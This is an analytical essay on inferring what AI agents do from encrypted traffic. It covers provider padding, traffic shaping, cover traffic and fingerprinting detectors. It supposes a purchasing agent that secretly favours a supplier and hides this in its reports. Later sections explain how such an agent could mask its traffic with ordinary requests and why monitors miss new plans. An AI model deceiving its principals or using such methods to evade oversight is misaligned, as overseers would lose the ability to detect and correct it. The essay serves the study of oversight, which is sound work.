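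OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a page in its current developer documentation, confirms that the padding is still in place. It is on by default and adds a small overhead. Developers can switch it off if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

Much less is known about how well the fixes work. Microsoft says it directly verified Azure's fix, but McDonald and Bar Or work for Microsoft, so that measurement comes from the company that deployed it. Neither they nor Microsoft published before-and-after scores for OpenAI, Mistral or xAI. The 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues didn't cover any provider's padding, so it can't serve as a retest.

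A provider's fix may also leave the user's connection unprotected. In the study that introduced NetEcho, Zhang and colleagues surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors run on their own websites. Many other chatbots belong to developers who buy access to a model through an API. The provider may pad or batch the stream it sends to the developer's server, but the server then forwards the text to the user unpadded, one token at a time.

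In the researchers' tests, a classifier choosing among ten topics was right 73% of the time on medical conversations and 81% on legal ones when given traffic from GPT-4o's API, which groups tokens. With traffic between users and a chatbot built on GPT-4o, the figures were 92% and 89%. The classifier was also right about 90% of the time on a simulated chatbot whose upstream model used padding. Developers could fix this by padding their own streams, but popular tools for building chatbots had no such feature when the researchers checked in 2025.

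### Why agents are harder to protect

Padding replies hides only part of what an agent's traffic reveals. Pouryousef and colleagues could still identify a team's task more than half the time without size information. Dangol tested countermeasures on agents more systematically, using three kinds of data that need to be considered separately.

The first is a live test with six classes of task, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Dangol generated the jobs, then sent their messages with the official A2A software and measured the resulting times and sizes. A classifier that saw only the agents' identifiers named the class every time. With only the timing it was right 84% of the time, with only the volume of data 68%, and with only the order and number of messages 45%. Because these signals overlap, removing any one of them from a classifier that had them all lowered its accuracy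 by at most 6 percentage points.

Dangol then sent the jobs over different kinds of connection:

| Connection | Accuracy | Accuracy with changing identifiers | Time per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | 99% | 92% | 0.26 seconds |
| Tor | 98% | 65% | 5.89 seconds |
| Nym | 97% | 73% | 8.26 seconds |
| Shaping: equal-sized messages at a fixed pace | 100% | 32% | 1.62 seconds |

Tor, which passes traffic through several relays, made the jobs 22 times slower. Nym, a mixnet that also delays messages and mixes them with other people's, made them 32 times slower. Both still leaked the task because they did little to change the pattern of messages at the agent's end of the connection. Shaping changes that pattern directly. Alone, it didn't help, because the identifiers still gave the task away, but when the identifiers also changed, it cut accuracy to about twice the level of guessing.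 It used nearly five times the bandwidth.

Oblivious HTTP, an existing internet standard, is another way to hide identities. It sends each request through a relay that can identify the sender but not read the content, then through a gateway that can read the content but not identify the sender. Accuracy was 65% with Oblivious HTTP alone and 52% when Dangol added shaping.

### The price of closing the last channel

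Shaping makes all messages look alike, but a longer job still needs more of them. To hide the number of messages, an agent also has to send cover traffic. For example, a connection that carries a 1,000-byte message ten times a second uses 864 megabytes a day in each direction, whether or not the agent is working. If the agent opens the connection only when it has a job, how long the connection stays open reveals how long the job takes. Dangol avoided this by stretching every job to the same number of stages.

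Dangol applied several defences to recorded traffic from the ordinary encrypted connection to compare their overhead. Dangol then trained the classifier on the protected traffic, as a determined observer would.

| Defence | Accuracy | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1 × |
| Rounding sizes up to a few fixed values | 99% | 1.5 × |
| Bursts of dummy messages | 98% | 1.2 × |
| Shaping with changing identifiers | 37% | 4.9 × |
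| Constant-rate cover traffic | 23% | 16.2 × |
| Constant-rate cover traffic with changing identifiers | 17% | 16.2 × |

The last row matches guessing, as it must in theory when every job produces the same distribution of traces. But when Dangol added cover traffic to Oblivious HTTP on a live connection, accuracy fell only to 30%, even though the connection used about 13 times the data and had 11 times the delay. Dangol attributes this to tiny timing differences that arose because all the programs ran on one machine. Consistent with that explanation, accuracy fell to 17% for a classifier without access to timing. Delays on a real network would probably hide such small differences, but Dangol didn't test this.

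On the second kind of data, jobs run by real sample agents, the classifier started at 67% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. Changing identifiers made almost no difference, because addresses had revealed little in this data. Shaping alone reduced accuracy to about 47%, and combining it with changing identifiers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, without any cover traffic. The number of messages revealed little to begin with, because each streamed reply was merged into a single observation. An observer who can record individual packets might learn more.

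The third is the simulation in which the classifier was still right 42% of the time with shaping and changing identifiers in place. The number and order of messages still carried a signal, but it was of little use to an observer who could act on only a few jobs. In the live test, the same kind of signal remained and accuracy was 37.5% with both defences, but such an observer also did hardly better than chance at picking out jobs of one class. A company that mainly fears a competitor getting ahead of its agents might therefore accept a cheaper defence than one that wants to keep its activities secret.

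Protection also depends on how many other companies adopt it. Dangol modelled what happens when only some of the parties that agents contact adopt shaping and changing identifiers. Accuracy didn't fall when a quarter were protected, because a partly protected job has a recognisable pattern of its own. It was 91% with half protected and 79% with three quarters, and reached 37.5% only when all were. The first companies to adopt such a defence would therefore pay for it but gain little protection.

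Changing identifiers also creates practical problems. In A2A, an agent can ask for updates to be sent to a fixed address. An agent without a lasting address has to keep checking for them instead. Many service operators also want to know who is making a request before their service does any work. Dangol suggests tokens that prove an agent is entitled to a service without showing whose agent it is. The service could then decide whether to accept a request, but its operator would have less information to investigate with if the agent later turned out to have caused harm.

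### When the observer is an overseer

A monitor on a company's network gateway collects the same kind of record as an eavesdropper on the same connection. A defence that makes all jobs look alike to the eavesdropper therefore makes them look alike to the monitor too, even though the employer may have every right to know what its agents are doing.

The padding that providers have deployed so far conflicts only mildly with oversight. It makes the content of replies harder to infer but leaves the address of the service visible, so an employer can still see that a laptop is contacting an AI company. Canale and Soulis's Agent Detector would work as well as before. A monitor that tries to infer the kind of work from message sizes would probably become less accurate. Constant-rate cover traffic with changing identifiers would interfere with oversight far more, because it is meant to remove every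 difference between jobs that such a monitor could use.

The usual reply is that the people responsible for an agent don't need to study its traffic. The operator's own software receives each message decrypted, discards the padding and can log the rest, and the model provider has to process every prompt. Neither loses anything when outsiders can't read the traffic between them. The operator can also record the true times and sizes of messages before any shaping, so an auditor can check them without reading the content.

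This reply is convincing for a company that runs its own agents and keeps good logs. Such a company should want strong protection, because its traffic is useful mainly to outsiders. Switching off OpenAI's padding to help its own network monitor would also be unwise, since that would expose the same signal to everyone else along the route.

The reply fails for people who have no access to the logs. They include an employer whose employee has installed an agent without permission, a hosting company that suspects a customer of using agents to attack other networks, and a regulator investigating an operator that won't cooperate. For them, traffic may be the only evidence. It can also help check the evidence an operator does hand over. If an operator's logs show 40 calls to a model, but a network record shows about 400 separate exchanges with the model's provider, an investigator would have good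 reason to ask about missing entries. With constant-rate cover traffic, the network record could look the same whether there were 40 calls or 400.

Dangol discusses a related conflict over reputation. Some proposals would have a central registry monitor all interactions between agents and score each agent's reliability. This is incompatible with hiding who contacts whom, and Dangol considers it a form of surveillance. Agents could instead carry signed statements from parties that have checked their work. An agent could then prove that it had completed a certain number of jobs to a certain standard without revealing whom it worked for. Alternatively, each pair of agents could build trust through their own dealings.

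Both alternatives could help a company choose a reliable agent. They are much less useful for finding misconduct, because a signed statement covers only the jobs that somebody checked, and an operator has no reason to submit the others.

Hiding the traffic signal would weaken outside oversight only to the extent that outsiders can learn from it now. Judging by Dangol's classifier, they would mainly lose a fairly good way to recognise routine work, since it is poor at recognising anything new. Losing simpler facts, such as how often an agent contacts a service, could matter more in an investigation.

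Leaving traffic readable for oversight also harms people. The eavesdroppers that concern McDonald and Bar Or include governments and internet providers looking for people who discuss a forbidden subject, and some of these same bodies might ask to oversee agents. No form of padding can let a government look for criminal agents while stopping it from looking for dissidents. Access to logs is easier to limit, because a law or contract can specify who may read them, for what purpose and with whose approval. It is probably better to protect the traffic and give particular overseers a right to the logs. But that right is little use against an operator who keeps no logs or whom nobody has identified.

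## Can a traffic pattern show an intention? The argument step by step

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy from the cheapest supplier. The agent has come to favour one supplier instead, and hides this in its reports. The claim that an observer could discover this from encrypted traffic alone depends on five premises:

1. Different intentions cause different traffic.
2. The difference survives changes of model, wording and workflow.
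3. The observer has labelled examples of the intention.
4. Alarms remain useful when bad runs are rare.
5. Nobody has shaped the traffic to conceal the difference.

If any of the five premises is false, the argument fails. No study has tested all five on an intention that an agent was actually hiding. But website fingerprinting is a useful precedent, because researchers have spent more than ten years checking whether its laboratory results hold up under real-world conditions.

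### Different intentions cause different traffic

An agent acts on an intention by taking steps, and many of those steps produce traffic. If the purchasing agent asks only its favourite supplier for a price, there will be no traffic to the other suppliers.

*ANT* offers some support for this premise. In its logs, tasks from the same scenario, such as checking a scientific claim and summarising several papers, used mixes of steps that were about 15% closer to each other than those of tasks from different scenarios. Deleting the traffic of one step from each run reduced accuracy at naming the scenario by 7 percentage points if the step was typical of the task, and by 4 points if it wasn't. So the steps that set one kind of work apart show up in the traffic. But 15% is a modest difference, and each scenario is a kind of work that could serve many intentions.

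The purchasing agent could also ask every supplier for a price and then order from its favourite anyway. An observer would see where the order went but not the prices, so they couldn't tell whether the favourite was the cheapest.

A harmful intention has to change some action sooner or later, but the change may lie entirely inside an encrypted message. Repeated choices provide a little more evidence. If one supplier wins 49 orders out of 50, an investigator has a reason to ask for the prices, although a supplier that was the cheapest would win just as often. The premise therefore holds for intentions that require unusual steps on the network, but not for those that only affect a choice between ordinary steps.

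### The difference survives changes of model, wording and workflow

By 2014, several studies had reported that they could recognise about 100 web pages over Tor more than 90% of the time. Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, asked how much of this success depended on training and testing under the same conditions. They trained a classifier on the home pages of 100 popular websites and then changed one condition at a time:

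| Change between training and testing | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A minor update of the browser | 76% | 72% |
| A major update of the browser | 63% | 12% |
| From Singapore to New York | 76% | 69% |
| From Leuven to New York | 67% | 9% |
| A second page loading in the background | 77% | 8–10% |

The computers in Singapore and New York were in data centres owned by the same company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. This probably explains why the move between Singapore and New York reduced accuracy much less than the move involving Leuven. Accuracy also fell below 50% in less than ten days as the pages changed.

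Juarez and colleagues did not closely examine the effect of changing several conditions at once. In *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025), Deng, Chen and colleagues evaluated newer methods under a wider range of difficulties, including defences, changing traffic and several open tabs. They conclude that the methods are hard to apply directly in practice because real environments often combine these difficulties.

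Human behaviour is another source of variation. Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, paid 30 people to browse 20 modern websites for more than 100 hours in total. They also had a script browse the same sites, and then tested nine classifiers. With scripted traffic for both training and testing, the best classifiers were right about 99% of the time. When the researchers trained them on scripted traffic and tested them on human traffic, accuracy was about 10% or less, compared with 5% for guessing. Even classifiers trained on human traffic were less accurate on people who were not in the training data, with one dropping from 76% to 47%.

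Classifiers trained on agent traffic have shown similar weaknesses. The classifier that Pouryousef and colleagues trained on one type of agent team did much worse on another, and Dangol's did little better than guessing on combinations of agents that were missing from its training data.

However, agents should be easier to imitate than people, because an observer can often collect training data by running the same agent with the same model. This removes much of the gap between scripted and human browsing. More varied training data can also help. When Song and colleagues had Claude browse as different characters and added this traffic to the human training data, one classifier's accuracy on an unfamiliar person rose from 54% to 77% in a test with five sites.

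Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, found that classifiers that ignored timing were much more robust to network changes than classifiers that used it. An observer trying to recognise an agent by its pauses may therefore have to train a classifier under network conditions close to the agent's own.

These replies make the premise plausible for an observer who knows the agent well and keeps the training data up to date. They don't help with changes the observer doesn't know about, such as a new set of instructions. Nobody has measured whether the traces of a particular intention survive such changes.

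### The observer has labelled examples of the intention

Labelled examples of website traffic are easy to make, since anyone who visits a site knows which site it is. But examples of misbehaviour usually come from agents that researchers have told to misbehave, as in *ANT*, and may not resemble misbehaviour that arises without such instructions.

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, measured how much this matters for websites. Tor sends each connection through three volunteer-run servers called relays. Whoever runs the last one, the exit relay, can see the site's name but not who is visiting it. By running an exit relay, the researchers could collect real visits with reliable labels. They trained one classifier on visits by an automated browser and another on real visits, then tested both for a week on identifying real visits to five chosen sites.

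The classifier trained on automated visits had an average precision of 0.03, and the one trained on real visits had 0.52. A perfect classifier scores 1. Even the 0.52 is favourable, because it comes from the best of ten sets of five sites. The sixth-best set scored 0.02.

In a separate test with popular sites, a classifier trained on real visits was more than 95% accurate at recognising five sites, but its accuracy fell below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that an observer could identify visits to a few chosen sites but probably couldn't monitor browsing in general.

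Shadbeh and colleagues argue that this underestimates the threat. An exit relay usually reveals the site but not the page, so a classifier trained on exit-relay data has to treat all of a site's pages as one category. A real observer could avoid the problem by visiting specific pages and recording the traffic. Shadbeh's team did this and mixed the recordings with real background traffic from a guard relay, the first of the three relays on a Tor connection. The best classifier caught 92.2% of the visits to the chosen pages, and 95.6% of its flags were correct.

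This is good evidence that real background traffic alone doesn't stop the method from working. It is weaker evidence that the method can recognize people's visits to the chosen pages, because the test visits to those pages also came from an automated browser. People might load the same pages in ways that produce quite different traffic.

Researchers could have this argument about websites because the exit relay gave them real labels to check their claims against. Collections of real visits have grown since then. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) released the first dataset of real Tor traffic in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) reports that the first large collection of this kind contains about 14 million visits over 91 days.

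A Tor exit relay shows where traffic is really going, but researchers have no equivalent way to observe intentions, because even an agent's own logs may not reveal them. An observer who trains a detector on staged misbehaviour therefore can't check whether it resembles real misbehaviour.

Companies could collect real examples from agents they catch misbehaving, which would help them recognise the same misconduct if it happened again. But a classifier trained only on examples from caught agents might be no better at finding the plans that other methods miss.

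### Alarms remain useful when bad runs are rare

One of the better detectors in *ANT*, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 85% of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose a company uses it on 10,000 runs, of which 10 are malicious. This is what one would expect on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 110 | 9,880 | 9,990 |

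The precision is

$$\frac{8.5}{8.5 + 110} \approx 7\%,$$

so the company would get about 13 false alarms for every true one. In the original test, 17 of the detector's 19 alarms were correct, but nearly one run in ten was malicious.

Juarez and colleagues found the same problem with websites. Their classifier caught 80% of visits to four monitored pages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other visits. If people visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. But the four pages, the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, made up 3.5% of page visits in a record of real browsing. At that rate, 53% of the flags would be correct, which would make the classifier fairly useful for detecting visits to Google. But a government would probably want to find visits to an obscure blog, and the classifier would be nearly useless for that.

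The newer result for Tor also depends on the base rate. Shadbeh and colleagues report their 95.6% precision with ten background visits for every visit to a monitored page. Their figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 18% if only one visit in a thousand were to a monitored page.

### What a small test can establish

The 7% is itself uncertain, because *ANT*'s test contained only 189 harmless runs. Five of the 13 methods raised no false alarm on any of them. If a detector's true false positive rate is $F$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is

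$$(1 - F)^{189}.$$

If the true error rate were 1.6%, a perfect result on 189 runs would still occur about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

TFusion, one of the five methods, caught 30% of the malicious runs in the test. At that rate, it would catch about three of the ten malicious runs among the company's 10,000. The test results are consistent with a true false positive rate of either zero or 1.6%. If the rate were zero, every alarm would be correct. If it were 1.6%, TFusion would also raise about 160 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

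Deep Fingerprinting wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless runs, so the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.1% to 3.8%. Even if its recall is exactly 85%, its precision for the company could be from about 2% to 40%.

A larger test would narrow this range. At this base rate and recall, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.085% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,500 harmless runs without a false alarm, nearly 19 times as many as in the test.

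More runs of the same tasks wouldn't settle the question, though. The harmless runs in *ANT* cover 17 tasks. A company's agents may do hundreds of others, some of which could set off the detector far more often than any task in the test.

### When a weak signal is still worth having

A detector can still be useful when 93% of its alarms are false, if a person checks them. The company in the example would have about 118 flagged runs to read, including 8 or 9 of the 10 malicious ones. A reviewer who read 118 runs chosen at random would have about a one in nine chance of finding any malicious runs.

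If each log takes 15 minutes to read, reviewing the flagged runs would take about 30 hours. That is manageable if the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month. If they complete that many in a day, the company would need about four full-time reviewers.

Bayes' rule shows how much a second check helps. Before the alarm, the odds that a run is malicious are 1 to 999. An alarm is about 77 times as likely for a malicious run as for a harmless one (85% divided by 1.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 13. If a second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes also flagged the run, the odds would rise to about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Reading the log could provide that check because it uses different information. A second traffic classifier would probably help less, because the same unusual but harmless runs would tend to set off false alarms in both.

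The company could also make its detector more cautious. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, argues that earlier methods failed on rare pages because their designers had tried to maximise recall, when precision mattered more. Juarez and colleagues had already found that ignoring a classifier's less confident guesses reduced its false alarms from 647 to 235 on a set of about 35,000 pages, with no loss of recall. But a cautious detector often misses more. An overseer may accept that for an agent that misbehaves every day, since there will be other chances to catch it, but not for one that could do serious damage in a single run.

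None of this would justify automatic punishment, because the company would be wrong about 13 times out of 14 if it blocked every flagged agent or disciplined the employee using it. An eavesdropper is in a worse position than the company because it usually has no log to check.

### Nobody has shaped the traffic to conceal the difference

Most agent traffic probably still satisfies this premise. Several model providers pad their replies, but padding leaves the addresses and much of the timing visible. In Dangol's experiment, hiding everything with constant-rate cover traffic used 16 times the bandwidth, which few companies would want to pay for.

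An observer can also adapt to weaker defences. Song and colleagues tested three defences designed for web browsing against a classifier that was trained on protected traffic to recognise ten sites. With 500 training examples per site, the defences lowered its accuracy from 61% to between 38% and 53%. With 2,000 examples, they lowered it from 76% to between 59% and 71%. More training data therefore offset much of the protection. But the observer needs labelled examples of the protected traffic, which are easy to collect for websites but hard to collect for hidden intentions.

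These defences are meant to stop eavesdroppers. An agent hiding something from its own company might not need padding. The purchasing agent can make its traffic look like an honest agent's by asking every supplier for a price, which takes a few extra requests.

An employer can forbid padding and dummy messages on its own network, and it could easily notice a constant stream of equal-sized messages from one laptop. But an agent could also conceal its pattern with ordinary requests that an honest agent would make, and the employer can't forbid those. The premise is therefore reasonable for an agent that doesn't know or care that anyone is watching its traffic. No study described here reports an agent changing its traffic to avoid detection, but the studies didn't give agents a reason to try.

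### Why a new plan is the hardest case

A plan that no agent has carried out before has no labelled examples. A standard classifier assigns every trace to the closest category in its training data, so it can't flag a trace as unfamiliar.

Juarez and colleagues saw this when they tested a classifier trained on 100 popular sites against pages that real people had visited. For one person, the classifier was wrong on 362 of 400 pages, partly because many of them didn't belong to any site in its training set. The researchers then let it label a page "unknown" when its confidence was low. Wrong answers fell to about 108, and right answers fell from 38 to 31. For another person, wrong answers fell from 344 to 32, but right answers fell from 56 to 27.

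Letting a classifier output "unknown" reduces false alarms about familiar categories. Treating "unknown" itself as an alarm, in order to catch new plans, would also flag harmless work, which is often new too. Suppose that 5% of a company's 10,000 runs are harmless but unlike anything in the training data, and that all 10 malicious runs are unfamiliar as well. The company would get about 510 alarms, and about 2% of them would be correct. The reviewer also wouldn't know from an alarm what to look for.

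Even this holds only if a new plan produces unfamiliar traffic. An agent can pursue a new aim without setting off the overseer's alarm if it uses familiar steps, as the purchasing agent does when it asks for prices and places an order.

### Which premises hold for which targets

The same five premises apply to anything else an observer might want to infer, with "intention" replaced by that target. The table gives a judgement for each of the five targets, based on the evidence so far.

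| Target | Does the traffic differ? | Does the difference last? | Are there labelled examples? | Are alarms useful? | Is the traffic unshaped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Partly | Yes | If the agent or model is common | Mostly |
| Activity | For distinctive steps | Little tested | Yes | For common steps | Mostly |
| Task class | For distinct kinds of work | Only partly | Yes | For common tasks | Mostly |
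| Next step | For routines | Rarely | For recurring jobs | For common jobs | Mostly |
| Intention | If it requires unusual steps | Unknown | Only staged ones | At best, as a reason to look closer | Doubtful |

Better classifiers and larger datasets could improve many of these answers. For example, researchers could test whether a classifier trained on agent teams with many different structures recognises their tasks more reliably. The lack of real examples of hidden intentions is harder to fix, because someone has to establish an agent's intention by other means before labelling its traffic.

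The detectors that found malicious runs in *ANT* belong in the row for task class, because they identified kinds of work that the researchers had openly assigned. An overseer can often guess an intention from the kind of work, and that guess may be enough to justify opening the log.
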